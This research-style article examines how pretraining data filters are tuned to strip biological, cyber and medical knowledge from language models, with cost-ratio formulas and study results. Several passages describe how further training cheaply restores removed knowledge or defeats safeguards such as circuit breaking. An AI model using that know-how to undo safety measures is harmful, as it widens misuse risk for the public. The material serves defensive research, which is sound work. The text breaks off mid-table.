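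For bad advice, how damage changes with the share of harmful items depends on how researchers test the model. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 medical answers, replacing between 0% and 100% of them with subtly harmful ones. He then asked the model unrelated questions about whether it would seek more resources or power than a task needed. The table shows how far the share of acceptable answers fell, compared with a model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

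| Harmful share of the medical answers | Fall with reasoning switched off | Fall with reasoning switched on |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 points | 0 points |
| 50% | 15 points | 1 point |
| 75% | 30 points | 1 point |
| 90% | 36 points | 9 points |
| 100% | 43 points | 12 points |

With reasoning switched off, adding the first quarter of the harmful answers did less damage than adding any later quarter, the opposite of the pattern for unsafe images. Most of the damage disappeared from the model's answers when reasoning was switched on. The shares of harmful answers tested are also far higher than any likely in a filtered web corpus.

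Harmful examples also differ in how much damage they do. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples changed almost nothing. Removing the fifth they estimated to be most influential lowered the rate to 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to nearly 55%. Filtering by how harmful each example looked had less effect. A high filter score may therefore be a poor guide to how much damage a document would do.

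The evidence on dangerous knowledge, the main worry behind biology filters, is indirect. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that models learn from a set of fact-rich documents only when its share of the training data exceeds a critical level, which depends on the model's size. A share too small to teach a small model anything may be enough for a larger one, so tests on small models could understate the damage from missed items. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) found, in models of at most 254 million parameters, that filtering out a language lost much of its effect once even a few of the target documents got through. If dangerous biology behaves like that, the damage per missed item (C_FN) is highest when the filter catches nearly all the dangerous documents.

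## Removing biological and cyber knowledge from open-weight models

Dangerous knowledge is hardest to contain in an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) for anyone to download. The developer cannot withdraw the model after people download it, and users can remove its other safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of further training consistently undo earlier safeguards trained into models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, warned that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

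Developers who publish weights therefore have reason to set C_FN high. Anthropic, which has also tested a filter for weapons knowledge, keeps its weights private and has other defences if the filter misses something. But a high C_FN justifies a low threshold only if the filter prevents the damage.

### Two or more terms, then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove knowledge that is fairly harmless itself but closely related to biological weapons, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their filter sends documents with two or more listed terms to a classifier. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and instructions.

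A term went on the word list only if a language model rated it as relevant to biological risk and at least 40% of its appearances in the team's labelled collection were in papers on the target subjects. The list has 6,178 terms, including some that are common in ordinary medical research, such as "microcephaly" and "memory b cells".

On labelled test documents, the word list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. More than a third of the test documents were about the target subjects, a far higher share than on the web. The list flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents. If 1% of all pretraining documents were about the target subjects, the list's precision on them would be about 12%. The team did not measure precision or recall on the pretraining data because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult.

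The classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT, reads a long document in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. Long documents are therefore more likely to be removed, as they were with the C4 word list. If the scores are calibrated, this threshold implies that a miss is 94 times as bad as a wrongful removal. The scores are probably not calibrated, since about a third of the classifier's training examples were about the target subjects. If only 5% of the documents that reach the classifier are about those subjects, Elkan's correction turns a score of 0.0105 into a probability of about 0.1%, and the implied ratio rises to about 900. The team settled on a threshold that removed about 5% of the later-stage data, and did not derive it from a judgment of how much worse a miss is than a wrongful removal.

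### What the stricter filter gained

The "strong" filter used the word list alone in both stages and removed 9.36% of later-stage documents. The "weak" filter was identical in pretraining but added the classifier in the later stage, where it removed 4.96%. The team also trained models with the classifier in pretraining. All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, so a shortage of text cannot explain the differences between them.

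Many questions in the standard test of biothreat knowledge are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could all answer correctly from the options alone. They also ran a second test that left the options out of the prompt and measured which one the model assigned the highest probability. They measured general ability as the average score on four tests of school and professional subjects, common sense and reading.

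| Pretraining filter | Later-stage filter | Biothreat, options shown | Biothreat, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list (strong) | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list (weak) | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

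All four filters reduced biothreat knowledge, and with the answer options hidden, the filtered models did little better than guessing. The differences between the filters were much smaller than this reduction. In the later stage, the strong filter removed about 3.9 million more documents than the weak one, yet the average of the two biothreat scores was only slightly lower (29.9% against 30.4%). With about 1,000 questions per test and one model per filter, a difference that small could easily be chance. The extra removals therefore had no detectable benefit, and the weak filter was the better choice if they had any downside.

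Much of the 2.4-point gap in general ability between the weakly and strongly filtered models in the table is probably random variation between training runs. Over 70% of the gap comes from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, on which the weakly filtered model scored 54.1%, the strongly filtered one 47.3% and the unfiltered one 47.1%. Removing virology papers should not make a model 7 points better at this test than an unfiltered one.

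The team also trained and published a model with the classifier's threshold raised to 0.5. That filter removed 0.94% of pretraining documents, about 4 million, compared with 35 million for the word list. They left this model out of their comparison of the filters, though it would be the most informative one for setting a threshold. If it had as little knowledge of biothreats as the other filtered models, about nine-tenths of the strong filter's pretraining removals would have been unnecessary.

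### Harmless documents and the tests that could miss them

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably remove many harmless documents. They printed 12 documents removed by the weak filter, two chosen at random from each of six sources. The documents include a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that Covid-19 cut short, a discussion among programmers about how to make their code harder to copy, and several medical texts on subjects such as Crohn's disease and lung transplants. None of the 12 looks useful for making a weapon. The sample is too small to estimate the filter's precision, and it gives every source equal weight although most removals came from scientific papers and web pages.

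The team found no apparent loss of ability outside biology, but its tests were poorly suited to finding the losses that such removals would cause. MMLU tests 57 school and professional subjects. The main comparison used 53 subjects unrelated to biology and a separate biology set containing only high-school and college biology. It left out virology and medical genomics because they overlap with the biothreat test. A model could therefore forget a lot about vaccines or infectious diseases without doing noticeably worse on either set. Even a 10-point fall in one of the 53 subjects would lower their average by only about 0.2 points.

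Filtering may have slightly lowered scores on the full MMLU test. The two models trained with the word list alone in the later stage scored 43.2%, compared with 43.9% and 44.8% for those trained with the classifier and 44.9% for the unfiltered model. But the full test includes virology, so part of any drop may come from losing knowledge the filter was meant to remove.

A better test would use harmless questions about the subjects in the removed documents, such as how vaccines work, how hospitals control infections and how the pandemic affected the economy. The models are public, so other researchers could run this test without training anything. Until someone does, C_FP for these filters is unknown, and good scores on unrelated subjects are not evidence that it is low.

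### How well the filter survives retraining

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge by training the finished models further on papers about the filtered subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the other safeguards could withstand. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text. It quickly stopped working after further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but the filtered models did not lose their protection this way.

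A filtered model could still answer questions well about a dangerous paper that a user put in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied papers. The team notes that someone who can find the right paper could also read it without the model's help.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing power for one of O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step retraining runs would cost about $50, which makes the 10,000-step figure less reassuring. O'Brien and colleagues agree that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands, and they expect suitable training data to be the main obstacle. The documents and questions they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to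 produce, and truly dangerous material may be harder to collect.

### Removing viruses from protein models

Some biological models learn from data that is already public. A protein is a chain of amino acids that scientists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters in millions of these strings. Developers have already filtered the data for such models. For example, the open version of ESM3 learned from data that excluded a large set of viral proteins. To measure what this kind of filter achieves, Maiwald and colleagues, many of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained versions of an older model, ESM-2, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

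The protein database records the organism each sequence comes from, so their filter needed no word list or classifier. They chose how broad a category to remove instead of choosing a threshold. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the database. The broadest removed all viral proteins and any proteins closely related to them, 4.8% of the database.

In the 650-million-parameter model, the narrowest filter raised prediction error on viral proteins by 0.102 units and the broadest by 0.161. The 0.11% of sequences removed by the narrowest filter therefore accounted for almost two-thirds of the effect, and each contributed on average about 70 times as much as each additional sequence removed by the broadest. Removing one group of viruses also had little effect on the model's predictions for other groups, so much of the broadest filter's additional effect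 was probably on viruses that do not infect people, such as those that infect bacteria. Worse performance on any viral protein counts as a success in the study, but it would be a loss for a researcher who wants to use viruses to kill harmful bacteria.

Even the broadest filter hardly changed performance on non-viral proteins. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein, and were scored by the correlation between their predictions and laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 when the training data contained no viruses. For non-viral proteins, it rose by 0.23 in both cases.

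At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.124, but the effect varied greatly between virus families. The correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. A developer worried about a particular virus may therefore learn little from the average over all viruses.

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the viral sequences they had withheld. Restoring the largest model's lost ability to predict viral sequences took between $47 and $79 of computing, less than half a percent of the computation in its original training. The cost rises with model size. At the same prices, it was about $1 for the 150-million-parameter model and $15 for the 650-million-parameter one, and the researchers think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. Even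 training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of the largest model's original gap in predicting viral mutations. Further training on harmless data can therefore weaken the effect of this filter, unlike the one for language models.

The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and ESM-2 models viruses relatively poorly even without filtering. Their tests also don't measure whether anyone could use a model to do harm.

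### What cheap reversal does to the threshold

If an attacker can restore whatever the filter removed, the filter prevents only part of the cost of a miss. Let s be the share of the damage that would come from people who retrain the model or get a retrained copy. Removing a harmful document then prevents only (1 − s) × C_FN, and removal is the cheaper course when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + (1 − s) × C_FN).

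If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful removal, the cut-off changes as follows.

| Share of damage from retrained models (s) | Cut-off probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 9% |

Nobody has measured s. A price of $80 would not deter anyone who can afford a laboratory, though they would also need the right data and some skill in training models. A filter is more likely to stop people who only type questions into a chatbot. However, one skilled person could retrain an open model and publish it for everyone else, which would push s towards 100%.

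Easy retraining also reduces C_FP, because a vaccine researcher can restore missing knowledge as easily as an attacker can. But it reduces C_FP by a smaller proportion than the cost of missing harmful documents, because most people who lose out from wrongful removals are ordinary users who would never retrain a model, while someone planning an attack has a strong reason to. The cut-off therefore rises, whereas it would stay the same if both costs shrank in proportion. If retraining undoes 90% of the benefit of removing harmful documents and 50% of the cost of removing harmless ones, the ratio of costs falls from 1,000 to 200 and the cut-off rises from 0.1% to 0.5%.

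Developers can lower s by making retraining harder. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most dangerous data, since their models needed examples from a virus family to predict its proteins well. Access is easier to control for new data than for sequences that are already public.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Retraining Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in October 2026, is a bigger job than retraining a protein model. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, about a thousand times as many as the largest protein model. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data before the open release.

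Moonshot compared two versions of the model on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, so the cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But Kimi K3, which Moonshot had already published, solved only 33.3%. The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the released version is still much more capable at hacking than K3.

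The effect may have been modest partly because the cuts came late. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, it kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. Hacking also depends less on rare facts than virology does. A model that can read code, find mistakes in it and test its own programs already has most of the skills it needs to exploit a flaw, and removing those skills would make it a worse programmer.

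It is unclear whether the cuts had that effect. Constantin reports that the released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. That is a strong score, but the article doesn't give the score of the version trained without the cuts, so it doesn't show whether the cuts lowered it. Ordinary coding tests might also miss the most likely loss, which is the ability to help security engineers find and fix flaws, since that work may require the knowledge Moonshot removed. Maier describes Moonshot's announcement as a launch post rather than a technical report.

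The benefit of the cuts also depends on which other models people can download. Moonshot said that it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. It reported that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, solved 85.7% of the hacking tasks. An attacker who wants the best open model could use DeepSeek's, so the cuts lower that attacker's success rate by 4.8 points, from 90.5% to 85.7%. This is about half the drop in K3.1 Pro's own score, from 90.5% to 81%. If another developer publishes an open model that scores above 90.5%, this benefit will disappear, but users of K3.1 Pro will still have any drawbacks the cuts caused.

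## Two experiments that varied the threshold: whole documents and single tokens

Moonshot compared its model with and without the cuts to hacking data, but did not show what a stricter or looser cut would have done. To choose a threshold, a developer needs to know how both harmful and harmless abilities change at several settings. Researchers at Anthropic measured this in 2025 with a filter that removed documents about weapons of mass destruction. In 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford measured it for medical text, and also tested a filter that removed single tokens and kept the rest of the document.

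### Anthropic's filter for weapons knowledge

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried several types of classifier to keep a model from learning about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Classifier | How it judges a document | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | A small language model, trained on labelled harmful and harmless text, scores it | Moderate |
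| Prompted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, checks it against written rules | High |
| Holdout loss | It is harmful if a model specialised in weapons text predicts it much better than an ordinary model does | High |
| FastText | A simple classifier looks at pairs of neighbouring words | Very low |
| Named entities | A text search measures how densely it mentions listed names | Lowest |

The team had no labelled documents for testing these classifiers, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. The harmless documents were answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. For the harmful ones, a version of the model that does not refuse requests answered questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for making weapons. The prompted classifier had the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number with 1 as a perfect score. It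 scored 0.96, and the fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team scanned it with the fine-tuned classifier. They also tested two filters that combined the fine-tuned classifier with either the prompted classifier or the list of names.

Chen and colleagues then trained pairs of models, one with the filter and one without, drawing the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. They repeated this at different thresholds and plotted the models' weapons knowledge against their harmless abilities.

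At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on any harmless test. Random guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance (2.9 of 8.7 points). If each figure's stated margin of 0.4 points is a standard error, the true reduction in that advantage is probably between 22% and 44%. Assuming a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%. Both models, which the team describes only as medium-sized, therefore knew little about weapons. Both scored below the 46% that can be achieved on the biology questions by always picking the longest option.

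When a filter removed too much, it mainly hurt performance on chemistry and biology. With the fine-tuned classifier, performance on prose, code, general knowledge and even chemistry and biology held up, while mathematics scores rose at some thresholds and fell at others. The team seems to have picked 0.939 after seeing these results, so luck may have made that threshold look better than it is. Training another pair of models at the same setting would give a fairer estimate.

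If the score were a true probability, a threshold of 0.939 would imply that a wrongful removal is 15 times as bad as a miss, an unlikely judgment for anyone worried about nuclear weapons. The score probably isn't calibrated to the web. If half of the classifier's training examples were harmful but only 1 in 1,000 documents in the corpus are, Elkan's correction for the difference in base rates turns 0.939 into a probability of about 1.5%. The threshold would then imply that a miss is about 65 times as bad as a wrongful removal. If 1 in 10,000 documents are harmful, the ratio is about 650. The team published neither the base rate nor the share of documents it removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers often omit how much data they filtered, which makes it hard to compare their results.

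### Why the best-scoring classifier failed

The prompted classifier had the highest F1, but when it was added as a second step, there was no sign of the intended reduction in performance on weapons questions. Models trained on data from the two-step filter did slightly better on these questions than models trained on unfiltered data, though the increase may be due to chance. The fine-tuned classifier worked better alone, and adding the list of names made no consistent difference.

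Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones. Every harmful document in their test directly answered a question about weapons knowledge. On the web, the same facts may be scattered through a textbook chapter that never mentions weapons. A classifier checking that chapter against written rules could reasonably pass it, and a model trained on it could still learn the facts. The team also suspects that harm is hard to define in a prompt and that labelled examples convey it better.

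The team read a sample of flagged documents and found that they contained the material it wanted to remove. This checked precision but could not reveal misses. Labelling some documents that the two-step filter had kept might have exposed the problem before anyone trained a model.

F1 scores also depend on the share of test documents that are harmful. The error rates below are invented, but they would produce the published F1 scores if half of the test documents were harmful.

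| | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98% | 90% |
| Harmless documents wrongly flagged | 6% | 1% |
| F1 if half the documents are harmful | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| F1 if 1 document in 1,000 is harmful | 0.03 | 0.15 |

At the lower base rate, the fine-tuned classifier is much better. In a million documents, the prompted one would catch 80 more harmful documents but wrongly remove about 50,000 more harmless ones. A change in base rate can therefore reverse the ranking of two classifiers even if their error rates stay the same. But a different base rate cannot fully explain why the two-step filter failed. A filter that caught nearly all the harmful documents would have reduced the model's knowledge, so the classifier must also have missed documents that mattered.

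### The cost ratio hidden in F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct removals, FP the number of wrongful removals and FN the number of misses. The formula looks neutral because it gives FP and FN the same weight. But choosing the threshold with the highest F1 still implies a ratio of costs, and the ratio changes with the classifier.

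Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that, for calibrated scores, the threshold with the highest F1 is half of that F1. The reason is simple. The denominator equals the number of removed documents plus the number of harmful documents in the corpus, so removing one more document adds 1 to it. If that document has a probability p of being harmful, removing it adds 2p to the numerator on average. F1 therefore rises only while 2p is greater than F1. Setting the cost rule's cut-off equal to F1/2 gives

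C_FN / C_FP = 2 / F1 − 1.

| Best possible F1 | Threshold | Wrongful removals that count as much as one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.48 | 1.1 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 99 |

The implied ratio depends on how good the classifier is and how rare harmful documents are, but not on how much damage a missed document would do. If engineers improve the classifier, the ratio falls, even though the harmful documents are just as dangerous. Lipton and colleagues also proved that a classifier that cannot tell documents apart gets its best F1 by removing the whole corpus. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) shows that maximising other versions of F1, including ones that give more weight to recall, also amounts to minimising total cost at some ratio.

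Christen et al. (2023), in *A review of the F-measure*, compare this to measuring with an elastic ruler. In their example, two classifiers are tested on 1,000 items, 300 of which have the property sought. One has a precision of 94% and a recall of 65%, and the other has a precision of 65% and a recall of 93%. Both have an F1 of 0.77. The classifier with higher recall finds 85 more of the 300 but wrongly flags 136 more of the other items, or 1.6 extra false alarms for each extra correct detection. A developer filtering out instructions for nerve gas would probably accept far more false alarms than that, and one filtering out mild swearing might accept fewer. Christen et al. advise researchers always to report precision and recall alongside F1.

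Anthropic's team used F1 only to compare classifiers. It chose its threshold by training models, which avoids the ratio hidden in F1. But ranking classifiers by their best F1 can still favour one that performs worse at the threshold the developer needs.

### Anthropic's later judgement

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, later explained on X why the company decided that filtering was not the right approach to chemical and biological weapons. Wei said that removing only very specific information had relatively small effects on what models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results, and making it work would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that models became much less useful for science. Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models use tools to look things up instead of relying on their training. The company preferred classifiers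 that check conversations while people use the model, partly because it can update them quickly against new attacks.

This is consistent with the 2025 experiment. A filter that cuts a model's measured weapons knowledge by a third without visible side effects is a research success, but the drop of 2.9 points may be too small to rely on for safety. Wei gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much broader the other filters were, how much they reduced scientific ability, or whether the team replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects.

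Wei's judgement also applies to a company that can monitor how people use its models. Even a partial reduction may be worth more for open-weight models. Wei did not rule out filtering for other threats, especially where the material has little peaceful use.

### Removing single tokens

Even a perfect document filter discards the harmless text in the documents it flags. Suppose a corpus has ten documents of 1,000 tokens each. Two are 90% medical, three are 30% medical and five contain no medicine, which makes 2,700 medical tokens and 7,300 others. The table compares a perfect document filter at three thresholds with a token filter that removes 90% of the medical tokens and 5% of the others.

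| Filter | Medical tokens removed | Other tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| Two most medical documents | 1,800 | 200 |
| Four most medical documents | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| All five documents with medical text | 2,700 | 2,300 |
| Single tokens | 2,430 | 365 |

The document filter has to discard more than four times as much harmless text as the token filter to reach the same recall, even though it ranks every document correctly.

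In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tested whether this advantage carries over to trained models. A language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it and adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. Under loss masking, the model still processes the flagged tokens as input but makes no adjustments for its predictions of them. Token removal also skips these adjustments, and it replaces each flagged token with a placeholder. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may learn something about medical words from their presence in the context. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

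Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they filtered out medicine as a stand-in and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject. Medicine included symptoms, treatments, virology and human physiology, but excluded psychology and public health. To label examples, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe. They found 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the features, so that it covered whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and used it to scan the corpus.

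The classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of the documents, and in 37% of documents more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The document filter flagged only 18%, so at least 19% of all documents stayed in the corpus even though more than a tenth of their tokens were medical.

To compare document and token filtering, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters on data filtered at thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then measured each model's loss on medical and biology articles. When the two methods raised loss on medical articles equally, token filtering raised loss on biology articles less.

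### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The advantage of token removal grew with model size. For models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, the researchers calculated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

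These ratios exaggerate the practical difference. Each further improvement in prediction takes much more computing power than the last, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in computing power. On two medical exams, token filtering and document filtering both reduced the models to around chance. The two methods differed more clearly when the models wrote their own answers to health questions. Models trained with token filtering answered correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, while document filtering had a weaker effect.

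The 7,000-fold and 30-fold figures also come from filters set to their highest F1, which was 0.89 for tokens and 0.94 for documents. If the scores are calibrated, the formula above implies that these settings weight a miss only about 1.2 times as heavily as a wrongful removal for tokens, and 1.1 times for documents. The figures therefore do not compare the filters at an equal loss in biology. The sweep from 3% to 50% makes that comparison, but only for a smaller model.

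Token removal was also harder to undo. Restoring the largest model's medical ability by further training took almost nine times as many tokens after token removal as after document filtering. *DETER* reports the opposite for a method that suppresses a subject during training. Suppressing only the medical tokens made the missing ability easier to restore than suppressing whole medical documents did, though it did less damage to the model's biology ability. Errors in the token labels may partly explain why the ability was easier to restore, so this result doesn't show that finer filtering is inherently weaker.

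In models of up to 521 million parameters, leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made the filter about ten times less effective, so a developer cannot save much effort by filtering only the data the model is trained on last.

### Bad labels and lower thresholds

Medicine is easy to label because it has its own vocabulary. To test the effect of worse labels, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their best classifier's decisions. The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping a tenth of its decisions would raise that to about 19%. The first small increases in error made the filter much less effective, and each further increase did less damage.

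They then tested whether a developer could compensate for a weak classifier by lowering the threshold. This removes nearly all the medical text and a lot of harmless text, but a large enough model can learn from the harmless text that remains. As models grew, more aggressive filters brought them closer to the ideal of poor medical ability and good general ability, but also made models of any given size worse at non-medical tasks. If the filter removes half the corpus, the developer has to find more data, repeat the remainder or accept a weaker model. Lowering the threshold can therefore make up for a weak classifier only if the developer has plenty of computing power and data.

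This experiment probably also understates the damage a biased classifier would do, because flipping decisions at random spreads misses and wrongful removals thinly across every subject and group. A real classifier could miss an entire branch of medicine or remove most harmless text in one dialect.

Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. Token classifiers trained on a weaker classifier's labels also outperformed that classifier, but document classifiers did not. Developers could therefore try token filtering for subjects where nobody can label each token precisely.

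### Refusing questions about a missing subject

A model that has not learned a subject may still answer questions about it. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Such an answer can harm a member of the public who relies on it, but on a test of medical ability it counts as a success for the filter.

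Rathi and Radford therefore trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary questions notably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering did worst, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. It did better when the researchers had the models produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, so the way they trained the refusals may be part of the problem.

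Small models trained with token filtering could tell medicine from other subjects, but had difficulty telling neurology from infectious disease. This would be expected if, as the researchers think, the models recognise health questions by their unfamiliar words. A developer who filters out all of medicine may therefore be unable to train the model to discuss headaches while refusing questions about viruses.

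### Choosing a point and moving the curve

Changing a filter's threshold trades removing more medicine against keeping more biology. Filtering tokens instead of whole documents lets the developer remove the same amount of medicine and keep more biology. To choose a threshold, the developer has to weigh the harm of leaving medicine in against the harm of losing biology, but token filtering is better however they weigh the two.

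A better classifier can also move the curve. Rathi and Radford compared several token classifiers, setting each to remove 20% of tokens so that differences in the amount removed could not affect the result. Those with better test scores generally made better filters. In Anthropic's experiment, however, the classifier with the best test score made the filter worse. One likely reason is that Rathi and Radford's final test of their medical classifiers used documents from the corpus they were going to filter, whereas Anthropic's test used synthetic answers to exam questions.

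Developers can also improve the trade-off by keeping the knowledge but making it removable. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method called GRAM, developed with AE Studio. It adds a separate group of neurons for each sensitive subject and lets only that group learn from text on the subject. The developer can later delete the group from the public version of the model and keep it in a version for, say, a vetted virology laboratory. With four subjects, one training run can produce 16 versions. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering out the data. This would lower C_FP for scientists who can get access, and so justify a lower threshold, though people without access would still lose any harmless knowledge stored in the deleted group. The tests measured only how well the models predicted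 text, and Anthropic has not used the method in its commercial models.

Neither token filtering nor GRAM has been shown to separate weapons knowledge from the science around it. Rathi and Radford filtered medicine, a broad subject that takes up a large share of their corpus, whereas weapons knowledge is rare and overlaps with ordinary chemistry and biology. When harmful tokens are rare, even a good classifier could flag far more harmless tokens than harmful ones. Rathi and Radford also note that their classifier looks for tokens about medicine, which may not be the same as the tokens that teach a model medicine. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives the example of hacking and defending against it. If the same knowledge serves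 both purposes, labelling it more finely will not help, and the developer has to decide how much defensive skill to give up.

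## How to set a threshold, with a worked calculation

Few teams that filter training data publish enough figures for outsiders to check their thresholds, and some set a quota instead of weighing the consequences of errors. To train a filtered model for comparison, *DETER* removed the highest-scoring documents until it had discarded 20% of the corpus's tokens. The threshold with the best F1 would have left 15% of the medical documents in place. A quota is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for how many of the discarded documents are harmful or how much damage they would do.

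A developer can choose a threshold more carefully in five steps, using a classifier's scores, a few tens of thousands of hand-labelled documents and the cost rule. The example is a corpus of 100 million documents, each with a score from 0 to 1, and all its figures are invented.

### Step 1: label a sample from every score band

The developer first needs to know how many harmful documents there are at each score. Labelling a random sample of the whole corpus would work, but it takes a lot of labels when harmful documents are rare. Getting within a fifth of the true base rate, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 divided by the base rate. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, give these figures:

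| Base rate | Random labels needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 865 |
| 1% | 9,508 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 |

Measuring recall can take even more. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that the number of random labels needed is proportional to

recall × (1 − recall) / (base rate × margin of error²).

At a base rate of 0.1%, measuring a recall of 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 246,000 labels.

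The developer can reduce the number of labels needed by sorting documents into bands by score and labelling a random sample from each band. Multiplying the harmful share of each sample by the size of its band, then adding the results, gives an estimate of the number of harmful documents in the corpus. Because people supply the labels, a poor classifier makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it. The estimate is most precise when the number of labels in each band is proportional to N × √(p(1 − p)), where N is the number of documents in the band and p is the share that are harmful. Nobody knows p at the start, so Wei and colleagues advise first labelling a small pilot sample from each band to estimate it.

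Sampling by band saved up to half of the labels in their simulations, and between 15% and 42% when they looked for personal attacks on six Reddit forums. The method works best when hardly any of the items sought have low scores. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages, very few of which score below 0.6. Labelling 60 paragraphs from each of ten bands cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

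For the invented corpus, the developer labels 64,350 documents.

| Score | Documents | Labelled | Harmful among those labelled | Estimated harmful in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
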